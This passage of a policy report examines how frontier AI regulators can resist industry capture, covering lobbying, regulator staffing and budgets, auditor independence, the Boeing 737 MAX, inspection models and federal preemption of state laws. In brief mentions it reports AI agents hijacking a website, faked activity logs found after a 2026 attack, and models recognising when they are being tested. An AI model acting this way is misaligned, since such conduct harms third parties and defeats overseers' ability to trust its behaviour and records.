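AI companies can also shape rules by funding policy institutes and fellowships. Politico reported in 2023 that companies including Google and Microsoft helped pay for AI fellows who worked in Senate offices. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise makes offices somewhat less likely to support the most extreme rules. That could be because the fellows share their sponsors' outlook or because the most extreme rules are often badly drafted.

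There is good evidence from other fields that these connections are valuable. A 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An AI regulator who hopes to work for a developer could be lenient in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

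Still, a government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would struggle to understand it. Christiano had spent years working on making AI systems safe, and there are few people with that experience who have never worked for a frontier developer. Wei and colleagues say that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

### Do companies want rules that burden their rivals?

When OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to toughen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier, some people suspected that the request fit a version of Stigler's original theory. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, said the new requirements could create a "moat" around established developers because smaller ones would have to pay for staff, monitoring and review committees. He also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026),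 in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

OpenAI had just built stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack. Suppose they cost $300 million a year. A rule requiring every company to adopt them would cost OpenAI nothing extra, while a rival without them would have to spend $300 million a year. But we can't infer the motive from the request alone, because an honest company would also ask for a rule that binds everyone in the race described earlier, where A can test without falling behind only if B has to test too.

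SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would spare a small startup most of the burden. The companies most affected would be Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which can all afford to comply. The argument that regulation protects large companies from competition is stronger for a company just above the threshold. A $300 million compliance program would take half the annual revenue of a developer earning $600 million, but only 0.6% for one earning $50 billion. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by phasing in the most expensive duties as revenue grows.

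Only three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study raised the idea that developers were using regulation against competitors. One of them said that developers had not yet made enough money from their products to bother, which is no longer true. Another said that legal barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested a more modest motive, that large companies like to turn what they already do into law so that they avoid new costs and their competitors have to catch up.

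Since then, the industry has seemed too divided over regulation to be making a united effort to shut out competitors. Two of the main donors to Leading the Future are investors who want lighter rules, and Anthropic has funded the opposing campaign. OpenAI's president, Brockman, donated in support of lighter regulation only months before the company asked California for stricter rules. These divisions weaken Stigler's prediction, because they give lawmakers a well-funded ally whichever way they want to vote. But the public may still lack an advocate, because all frontier developers benefit from low penalties and friendly auditors, and none has much reason to campaign against either.

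### Which safeguards would help?

Rules on changing jobs are the most familiar safeguard. Former US senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and senior staff face shorter bans, but both can still advise a company on its lobbying. A longer ban would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make it harder to recruit engineers who could earn several times as much at a frontier developer. Requiring officials to sell their AI shares would exclude fewer useful people, since they could still work in the industry later. One academic told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know the AI industry well enough to review conflicts of interest, so stricter rules would need better-trained reviewers.

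Most of the experts in that study doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough, and one thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with lawmakers would help only slightly. The Brussels figures support this view, because registering meetings let outsiders count them, but industry still got 77% of them. A better rule might require lawmakers and agencies to publish any draft text that a company gives them. Critics found the weaknesses in Anthropic's draft within days, but they saw it only because somebody leaked it. Companies might respond by giving advice over the phone, though it would be hard to dictate a whole bill that way.

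Funded public advocates address Stigler's problem more directly. No household will hire a lawyer over $8, but 100 million households could pay for a very good one at a few cents each. California's Public Advocates Office already argues for electricity and gas customers before the state's utility regulator. Consumer groups that contribute substantially to a decision can also recover their costs, which the utilities pass on to their customers. A similar office for AI could examine companies' proposals, hire its own engineers and go to court when an agency ignored its evidence.

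Such an office would have to choose between members of the public who want different things. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills, but some people want AI companies to slow down, and others want a medical model released as soon as possible. AI companies could also try to capture the office, especially if legislators who received AI money controlled its budget. Funding the office through a fixed fee on frontier developers would protect it better than a yearly budget vote. A $10 million fee would be 0.02% of the imaginary company's $50 billion in revenue, and less than the $15 million Public First spent trying to elect Bores.

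## Do governments have the staff and access to check compliance?

A regulator that resists every lobbyist can still fail if it has too few people to read what companies send it. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its rules. For frontier AI, it consists of people, money, technical expertise, access to models and records, and the legal authority to act. More of one rarely makes up for the lack of another. A hundred good engineers can't inspect a test environment if the developer may lawfully keep them out, and a legal right to inspect it does little good if nobody in the office understands what's inside.

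### Four offices compared

The EU AI Office has the most authority of the four but few staff to use it. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament in 2026 that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and a second unit, which handles regulation and compliance, together employed 71 people when enforcement began. The Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, so it had about two people in these units for each company.

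The Commission expected to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027, bringing their total to around 111. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Nobody has supervised frontier developers for long enough to know the right number, but even Pour Demain's lower figure is more than twice the number of staff at the start. The Office's workload is also growing, because it now supervises AI products that a developer builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 people for such extra duties.

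CAISI, the US testing office, has much less money. Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $1.85 billion and set aside $10 million of it for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The imaginary company earns $10 million in less than two hours. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, that sum would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that CAISI's assigned work on AI readiness needs at least $84 million a year, so the request would cover at most a third.

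CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST has filled in since. The center has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. In the fall it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry.

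The UK AI Security Institute has staff and money but no frontier AI law to enforce. Transformer reported that it employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical staff. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million. The institute can test a model thoroughly if the developer cooperates, but it can't fine a developer that refuses or ignores the results.

California's Office of Emergency Services, whose staff mainly prepare for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, receives companies' reports under SB 53. The law gives it no power to test a model or demand the records behind a report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists and whistleblowers, and on the attorney general suspecting a violation. Arnold and Llerena say that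 some state laws restrict what officials can do with companies' assessments of internal use, so a state agency might receive a worrying assessment and be unable to pass it to federal experts.

| | EU AI Office | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | California's Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Over 140, about 40 on AI safety | Small, with no permanent director | About 250, some 90 technical | AI is one small duty of a disaster agency |
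| **Money** | €46.5 million at the start | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Part of the state's emergency budget |
| **Access to models** | Can demand it | Companies volunteer it | Companies volunteer it | None |
| **Authority** | Fines, restrictions and recall | None over releases | None over releases | Receives reports; the attorney general can sue |

### Can a regulator hire the right people?

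Governments offer technical staff much less than leading AI companies do. Transformer reported in 2025 that recent job advertisements for the EU AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn packages worth $1 million or more. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, or about $90,000 to $195,000. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and California's scales for senior technology specialists stop at around $150,000.

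No government can match the companies' pay, but some experts will accept much less money for work they believe in. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK institute, and the AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google. The UK institute can pay more than the British civil service normally does, and many of its technical posts are open to people of nearly all nationalities. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

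The AI Office hires only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and takes several months to hire someone. Some applicants take other jobs while they wait. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. By July 2026 the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. Frontier developers can release several models in the time it takes to fill such a post.

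The companies also recruit from the small group of people who understand both the technology and the law. One person who worked on Ziosi's report about implementing SB 53 has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another went to Anthropic and an adviser went to OpenAI.

### Why access matters as much as staff

The most detailed independent account of the Hugging Face attack came from researchers whose access OpenAI controlled. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research nonprofit, examined only 18 days, from June 26 through July 13, 2026, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to investigate three subjects, Mission Local reported:

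- how effective OpenAI's safeguards related to the incident were;
- how far its security failures extended;
- how well it had investigated the problem and fixed it.

Within these limits the researchers did useful work, including finding the faked activity logs. The narrow scope may also have helped them finish by late August, and a company expecting lawsuits has reason not to invite a published verdict on its negligence. But a regulator needs that verdict. Examining the excluded subjects would have shown whether OpenAI followed its safety framework and whether it ignored a warning. The date limits also excluded an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, more than three weeks before the period the researchers could examine. Mission Local cited a Reuters report linking OpenAI to that incident.

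Many violations leave no trace in the model. If a company promised 60 days of testing and stopped after 20, an inspector might never discover that by questioning the finished model. The inspector would need test logs, emails and conversations with employees. The European Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

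Better access raises the probability that a violation leads to a fine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator examines one release in five. Its testers would find a particular violation a quarter of the time with an ordinary customer's access, and three quarters of the time with an employee's. Half of the violations they find lead to a fine. The probability of a fine with customer access is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.025. The last column gives the fine needed to outweigh a gain of $200 million.

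| Staff | Access | Probability of a fine | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | Customer | 0.025 | $8 billion |
| Doubled, to examine two releases in five | Customer | 0.05 | $4 billion |
| Present level | Employee | 0.075 | $2.7 billion |
| Doubled | Employee | 0.15 | $1.3 billion |

In this example, better access lowers the necessary fine more than doubling the staff does. As the last row shows, the regulator needs both to bring the fine below $1.5 billion, the most the EU could impose on the imaginary company.

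Models often recognize that someone is testing them, which weakens what any tester can conclude from their good behavior.

### When companies choose their own auditors

If governments can't hire enough experts, they can make companies pay private auditors instead. This saves public money, and audit firms can offer better salaries than a ministry can. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may be reluctant to report bad news.

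The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in a 2013 study of factories in Gujarat, India. The state required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor, agreed a fee and paid it. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to different rules for two years.

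The researchers assigned each factory in this group an auditor at random, so factories could not choose their own. The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool that the factories did not control. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people.

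Factory emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the common pool and the repeat measurements because factories got all three together, so a government that copied only one might not get the whole effect.

### What extra inspections did

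The same four economists published a second study in 2018, on what happened when Gujarat's regulator sent its own inspectors to factories more often. For a random half of the 960 factories in the study, the researchers paid for enough extra visits to reach the minimum the rules required, which more than doubled the number of inspections.

Inspectors found more violations at these factories, but average pollution barely fell. Before the experiment, the regulator already used many of its scarce visits on factories it suspected of extreme pollution, and it reserved its heavy penalties mostly for them. The extra visits went to factories at random, so inspectors often found offenses that the regulator did not consider worth punishing. The researchers estimated that visits the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

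The two studies together suggest that extra staff help most when they know where to look and the regulator will act on what they find. The AI Office's 40 new posts could make a big difference if the new staff use incident reports and whistleblowers to decide which laboratory to visit, but the effect could be small if they spend their time reading more documents from every company.

Neither study's findings transfer directly to AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but an AI auditor may have to judge whether a company's testing was "appropriate", and two honest auditors could disagree. That makes false reports harder to expose, so the auditor's independence probably matters even more.

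### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A government can also let a company's own employees do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades. At Boeing, for example, engineers design an aircraft, and other employees, whom the FAA authorizes to act on its behalf, confirm that much of it meets the rules. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

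Delegation had seemed to work. Between the spring of 2009 and the end of 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. But in October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

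A 2020 House Transportation Committee report found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't know this when they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". According to the committee, at least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this result, and none told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees with that authority, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

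The FAA had the legal authority to refuse to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it didn't have enough of its own engineers following the design. About 45 FAA employees oversaw an organization of roughly 1,500 people inside Boeing. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. An agency that relies on a company to explain its product has trouble noticing when the explanation is wrong.

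AI developers already do most of the checking that AI laws require. They design the tests, run them and write the summaries. An AI regulator is in some ways worse off than the FAA was, because AI lacks aviation's detailed engineering standards and long record of accidents. Boeing's authorized employees also had a formal duty to the FAA, while a developer's safety team works only for the developer.

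### Would audits of AI companies do better?

Illinois's audit requirement is better than relying on the company alone, because it brings in an outsider. But it will have the same weakness as the old system in Gujarat wherever the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would also depend on the developers that hire them. This dependence could be stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat, where an auditor who lost one factory could find hundreds of others. An auditor who offends one of the nine frontier developers loses a ninth of the market, and the other eight will learn of the dispute.

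Illinois could copy the Gujarat reforms without writing any new safety standard. Developers would pay a fee into a common fund, and a state office would pick each auditor at random from a qualified list and pay it from the fund. A second team would repeat part of the work for a random sample of audits. If nine audits cost $2 million each and the state repeated two in full, the total would be $22 million a year. That is about $2.4 million per developer, which the imaginary company earns in less than half an hour.

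Developers would object that a randomly chosen auditor might understand their systems poorly or leak their secrets. Drawing from a list of qualified auditors who had passed security checks would reduce both risks, though the list might be short because there are so few experts. Before each draw, the office would also have to exclude anyone who had recently worked for the developer or its main rival. A developer could keep the same auditor for two or three years to avoid explaining its systems to a new one every year.

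An auditor also needs better terms than METR and Redwood Research had. If the law doesn't say which dates and subjects the audit covers, the company can use the contract to exclude the most embarrassing ones. A clean report on 18 days could satisfy the law without covering the other 347. Illinois's auditors check whether a company followed its own policies, so they need at least every record relevant to those policies from the whole year.

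A regulator still has to read even a perfect audit, understand it and decide whether to sue. After audits in Gujarat became honest, factories there cleaned up, partly because the state could shut down the worst of them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that outside auditors could collect the facts after an AI incident, but they also want the agency to have its own investigative powers and staff.

### Who should pay for the regulator?

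The simplest way to pay for more staff is to charge the industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms a supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. That formula wouldn't work well for AI, because a frontier developer that made a loss would pay nothing. A fee based on revenue or computing use would be more reliable. The European Commission would have to draft the rules for such a fee carefully. In 2025 an EU court annulled its fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because it had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

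Fees can make an agency depend on the companies it supervises. Since 1992, drug makers have paid the FDA fees that now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. Reviews became much faster, which helped patients too. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis, and rushed decisions are only one possible explanation.

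Lawmakers can make the agency less dependent on the companies that fund it by setting the fee in a permanent law and giving companies no say in how the agency spends it. The agency should also receive the same amount whether it approves a model or blocks it. Donations are riskier because a donor can stop giving. The Institute for Progress recommends a foundation attached to NIST that would pay for training and partnerships with industry. The foundation could bring in experts quickly, but it would be a poor way to pay the people who test the donors' models.

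CAISI already has a mixed purpose. The US Department of Commerce announced it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. In its budget request, NIST says the extra $17 million would pay for testing and also help speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI. An office that has to promote a product will find it harder to publish bad news about it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely for this reason, and made a new agency that didn't have to promote nuclear power responsible for regulating it.

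### Higher pay and borrowed staff

Paying 160 supervisors an extra $200,000 each would cost $32 million a year, which the imaginary company earns in less than six hours. The supervisors would still earn far less than the best-paid engineers, but people who already want the job would give up less income to take it. The difficulty is mostly political, since an AI specialist could earn more than the minister in charge, and other officials would want raises too.

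The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the U.S. Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research center, run under contract by an outside organization. Such centers can usually pay more and hire faster than the civil service. The government would still need some experts of its own, because otherwise it would depend on the contractor much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

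Governments can also borrow engineers from AI companies through secondments, in which the company often keeps paying the salary. These engineers know the technology and can start quickly. But an engineer who will return to OpenAI in a year has a strong reason not to embarrass the company, and may learn things about Google that would be useful to OpenAI. Universities are a safer source, though many AI researchers there also take company money. A regulator could have company engineers train its staff but exclude those engineers from decisions about any particular developer.

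### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have offices there, walk around unescorted and talk to workers every day, so they can notice a problem that nobody has written down. Stationing three inspectors at each of nine frontier developers would take 27 people, fewer than the 40 posts the AI Office hopes to fill in 2027. But most of those developers are outside the EU, and the US and Chinese governments might not welcome European officials working permanently inside their leading companies.

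The AI Office is considering using outside experts. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised some evaluators this kind of access. The workshop will cover questions including who should judge whether an evaluator is qualified, how to settle disputes over what the evaluator may see, and when a developer may delay or censor a report. Each of these issues came up, in effect, in the terms that METR and Redwood Research accepted.

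A company that invites an embedded evaluator can usually end the arrangement, but a nuclear plant can't remove its resident inspectors. The AI Office could narrow this gap by appointing embedded experts under its own power to evaluate models. These experts would answer to the Office, and a developer that refused them access would risk a fine.

Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff may also start to think like them. The nuclear commission normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI changes so fast that a limit of two or three years might make more sense. The workshop will cover both rotation and a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with the developer. The drawback of rotation is that each new inspector needs months to learn how the company works.

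### Sharing the work between countries

Governments could also divide the testing among themselves. If four governments each test one model from each of nine developers, they run 36 evaluations, many of them nearly identical. If they evaluate each model once, jointly, the same staff can spend four times as long on it. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea already belong to a network that is developing common testing methods, Christoph notes. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement to protect it, according to Arnold and Llerena. Under such an agreement, the UK institute's testers could help the AI Office judge evidence that the UK has no legal power to demand.

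If governments shared testing, developers would have fewer teams to accommodate, but they would worry about how many governments held their secrets. A country could also hold back a finding that embarrassed one of its own companies, and CAISI's move toward the White House won't reassure its partners. If every government relies on the same test, none of them will catch the problems it misses.

Aviation regulators have shared work in this way for decades, and many of them relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, some grounded the plane before the FAA did. China acted on March 11, 2019, and the EU's aviation agency followed on March 12, while the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13.

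## Does rivalry between companies and between governments weaken the rules?

Governments that could share the work of testing AI models also compete for the companies that build them. According to one theory, this competition leads to a race to the bottom, in which a government relaxes its rules to attract or keep an industry, its neighbors do the same, and they all end up with weaker rules than they wanted. According to a rival theory, a large market's strict rules can spread to other markets, because companies would rather make one product than two. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*.

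### When does a strict rule spread?

A race to the bottom is most likely when a company can escape a rule by moving. For example, a company can choose Delaware's corporate law by incorporating there, even if its offices are somewhere else. AI laws are harder to escape. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. Companies can still move data centers, though. A government may also soften its rules to help a national favorite, as France tried to do for Mistral.

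Vogel's example was cars. In 1967 Congress let California set stricter emission limits than the rest of the country, and ten years later it let other states adopt California's limits. Carmakers often found it cheaper to build one cleaner car for several states than a separate car for each. But California needed federal permission, and in 2025 Congress voted to revoke that permission for the state's newest car rules.

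The law professor Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that the EU's rules spread when its market is too big to abandon, the EU has the expertise and the will to enforce strict rules, and its customers can't move out of reach. The product must also be hard to split into regional versions. The spread of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, depended heavily on that last condition. In 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook instead switched about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish terms of service to its American ones so that the GDPR wouldn't cover them.

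An AI company can easily release a model later in one region than in others, but training a separate model for that region is expensive. Suppose the EU required two more weeks of testing before release, and a company's new model would earn about $100 million a week, a fifth of it in the EU. Delaying the release everywhere would cost $200 million in sales, while delaying it only in the EU would cost $40 million, so the company would launch elsewhere first. Now suppose the EU required developers to remove certain dangerous biology data before training. If training a separate European model cost $500 million, and using the cleaned data everywhere cost $100 million in lost sales, the company would train one model on the cleaned data for everyone. Companies are therefore more likely to follow a rule worldwide if it covers training or the security of model weights than if it covers release dates,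 labels or age checks.

Companies have already delayed or withheld AI products in some regions. Meta withheld its image-capable Llama models from the EU in 2024, Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until 2025, and OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the EU almost three months after the United States. The companies were mostly concerned about privacy or competition law rather than the AI Act. Still, a government that writes a strict rule has to consider that its own citizens may get the product last, and that companies will tell them the rule is the reason.

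### How far did New York and Illinois copy California?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar. They share the same computing and revenue thresholds, and all three require developers to publish a safety framework. California going first doesn't fully explain the similarities, because in July 2025, before its SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was already comparing bills in California, New York and Michigan that would all have made large developers publish safety protocols.

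*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also casts doubt on the idea that the Brussels effect explains why American and European rules look alike. Many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups worked on both. Rishi Bommasani, for example, helped write both California's expert report and the EU's Code of Practice. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from an order President Biden signed in 2023.

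New York's final law moved closer to California's, mostly by becoming weaker. Lawmakers removed independent audits, whistleblower protections, and coverage of some cheaper models that had learned from larger ones. They also made it stricter in a few places, for example by adding loss of control to the listed dangers. Illinois kept most of the text the two laws share and added the audits that both states had dropped. Experts still disagree on some details, such as Illinois's usual deadline for incident reports, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives as 72 hours and CSIS gives as 15 days.

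So something like the California effect did occur, but the rule that spread was moderate. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. A developer that already publishes a safety framework has little reason to fight a law requiring one, and good reason to want the next state to use the same wording.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

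The federal government has tried repeatedly to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a budget bill, which passed the House. Negotiators cut the ban to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried to add preemption to a defense bill, but that attempt also failed. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's office, 2025) reports that Rob Bonta and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general had objected to it.

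President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't void a state law, because only the Constitution, acts of Congress, treaties and properly authorized federal regulations override one. Trump instead directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no such power.

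The administration's clearest success came in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, its first attempt to have a state AI law struck down, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to consider race and sex. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that relies largely on notifying the people affected. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC thought the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

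The lawsuit probably made that retreat easier, but Colorado had already postponed its law after industry complained. The order didn't stop states from enacting frontier AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of it, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 seven months later.

The proposals in Congress have meanwhile become narrower:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What states could still do |
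|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that restrict or regulate AI, for ten years | Pass laws that make AI easier to use |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of a model, for three years | Regulate how companies offer and use AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, set purchasing rules |
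| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Keep or pass stricter laws |

According to Roll Call, the June draft would have overridden California's law on training-data summaries, which xAI had failed to suspend in court. The draft's line between development and use would also be hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a state law on how companies offer chatbots would probably survive, but one that forced a company to retrain its chatbot might not.

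The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, although the clause forbids "new" duties and so might seem to spare laws already in force. Trahan, a Democrat, changed her position after her party won the House in November. Her revision would set a national minimum and let states go further, though somebody would have to decide whether, for example, a state law that requires faster reports but no audits counts as stricter.

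### One national rule or fifty experiments?

Trahan and her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, argued for a single rule in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers build the most advanced models in one state and people use them in all 50, so protection shouldn't depend on where someone lives. Developers would also have one law to follow instead of dozens. There is also a democratic argument, since people in Ohio can't vote in California but California's legislature can affect which models they get.

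OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

The argument about cost is weaker for frontier developers than for other companies. If each state's paperwork cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, all 50 states' paperwork would cost the imaginary company $100 million, or 0.2% of its revenue. Conflicting duties would be worse than extra paperwork, because a company can't obey both, but the three existing frontier laws are similar enough to avoid that problem. The patchwork is a bigger problem in areas such as hiring and chatbots, where states have passed many different laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those in place.

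The argument for state experiments is that little is known about which rules work. Illinois is trying mandatory audits and California isn't, so Congress could compare the results in a few years. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to reject preemption, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling".

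A ceiling is especially risky when Congress is slow to raise it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. If Congress had locked in the definition of a reportable incident in 2025, states would have had to wait for Congress to close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

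A national minimum like Trahan's seems the best compromise, because it would protect people in states that have passed no rules of their own and still let Illinois try stricter ones. Companies would not get the certainty of a single rule, which is much of what they wanted from Congress. Some Republicans may also see little point in a preemption clause that leaves the strictest state laws in force.

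### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

The EU postponed some of its AI rules in 2026. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027. The package gave high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2, 2028, as Help Net Security reports.

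The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many EU countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. It also wanted to cut costs for European businesses, which had become a priority after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind economically.

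In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed the delay. American officials were pressing too. Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" of AI in a Paris speech in February, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission was considering a delay under pressure from the US government and large technology companies.

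A race to the bottom could explain this sequence, but so could the simpler fact that the standards weren't ready. But the EU kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which apply directly to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If American pressure had been decisive, those would have been the obvious rules to delay. Delaying the high-risk rules most helped the many businesses, including European ones, that make or use high-risk systems. It hurt people such as job applicants, who must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against a faulty screening tool.

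### What about China?

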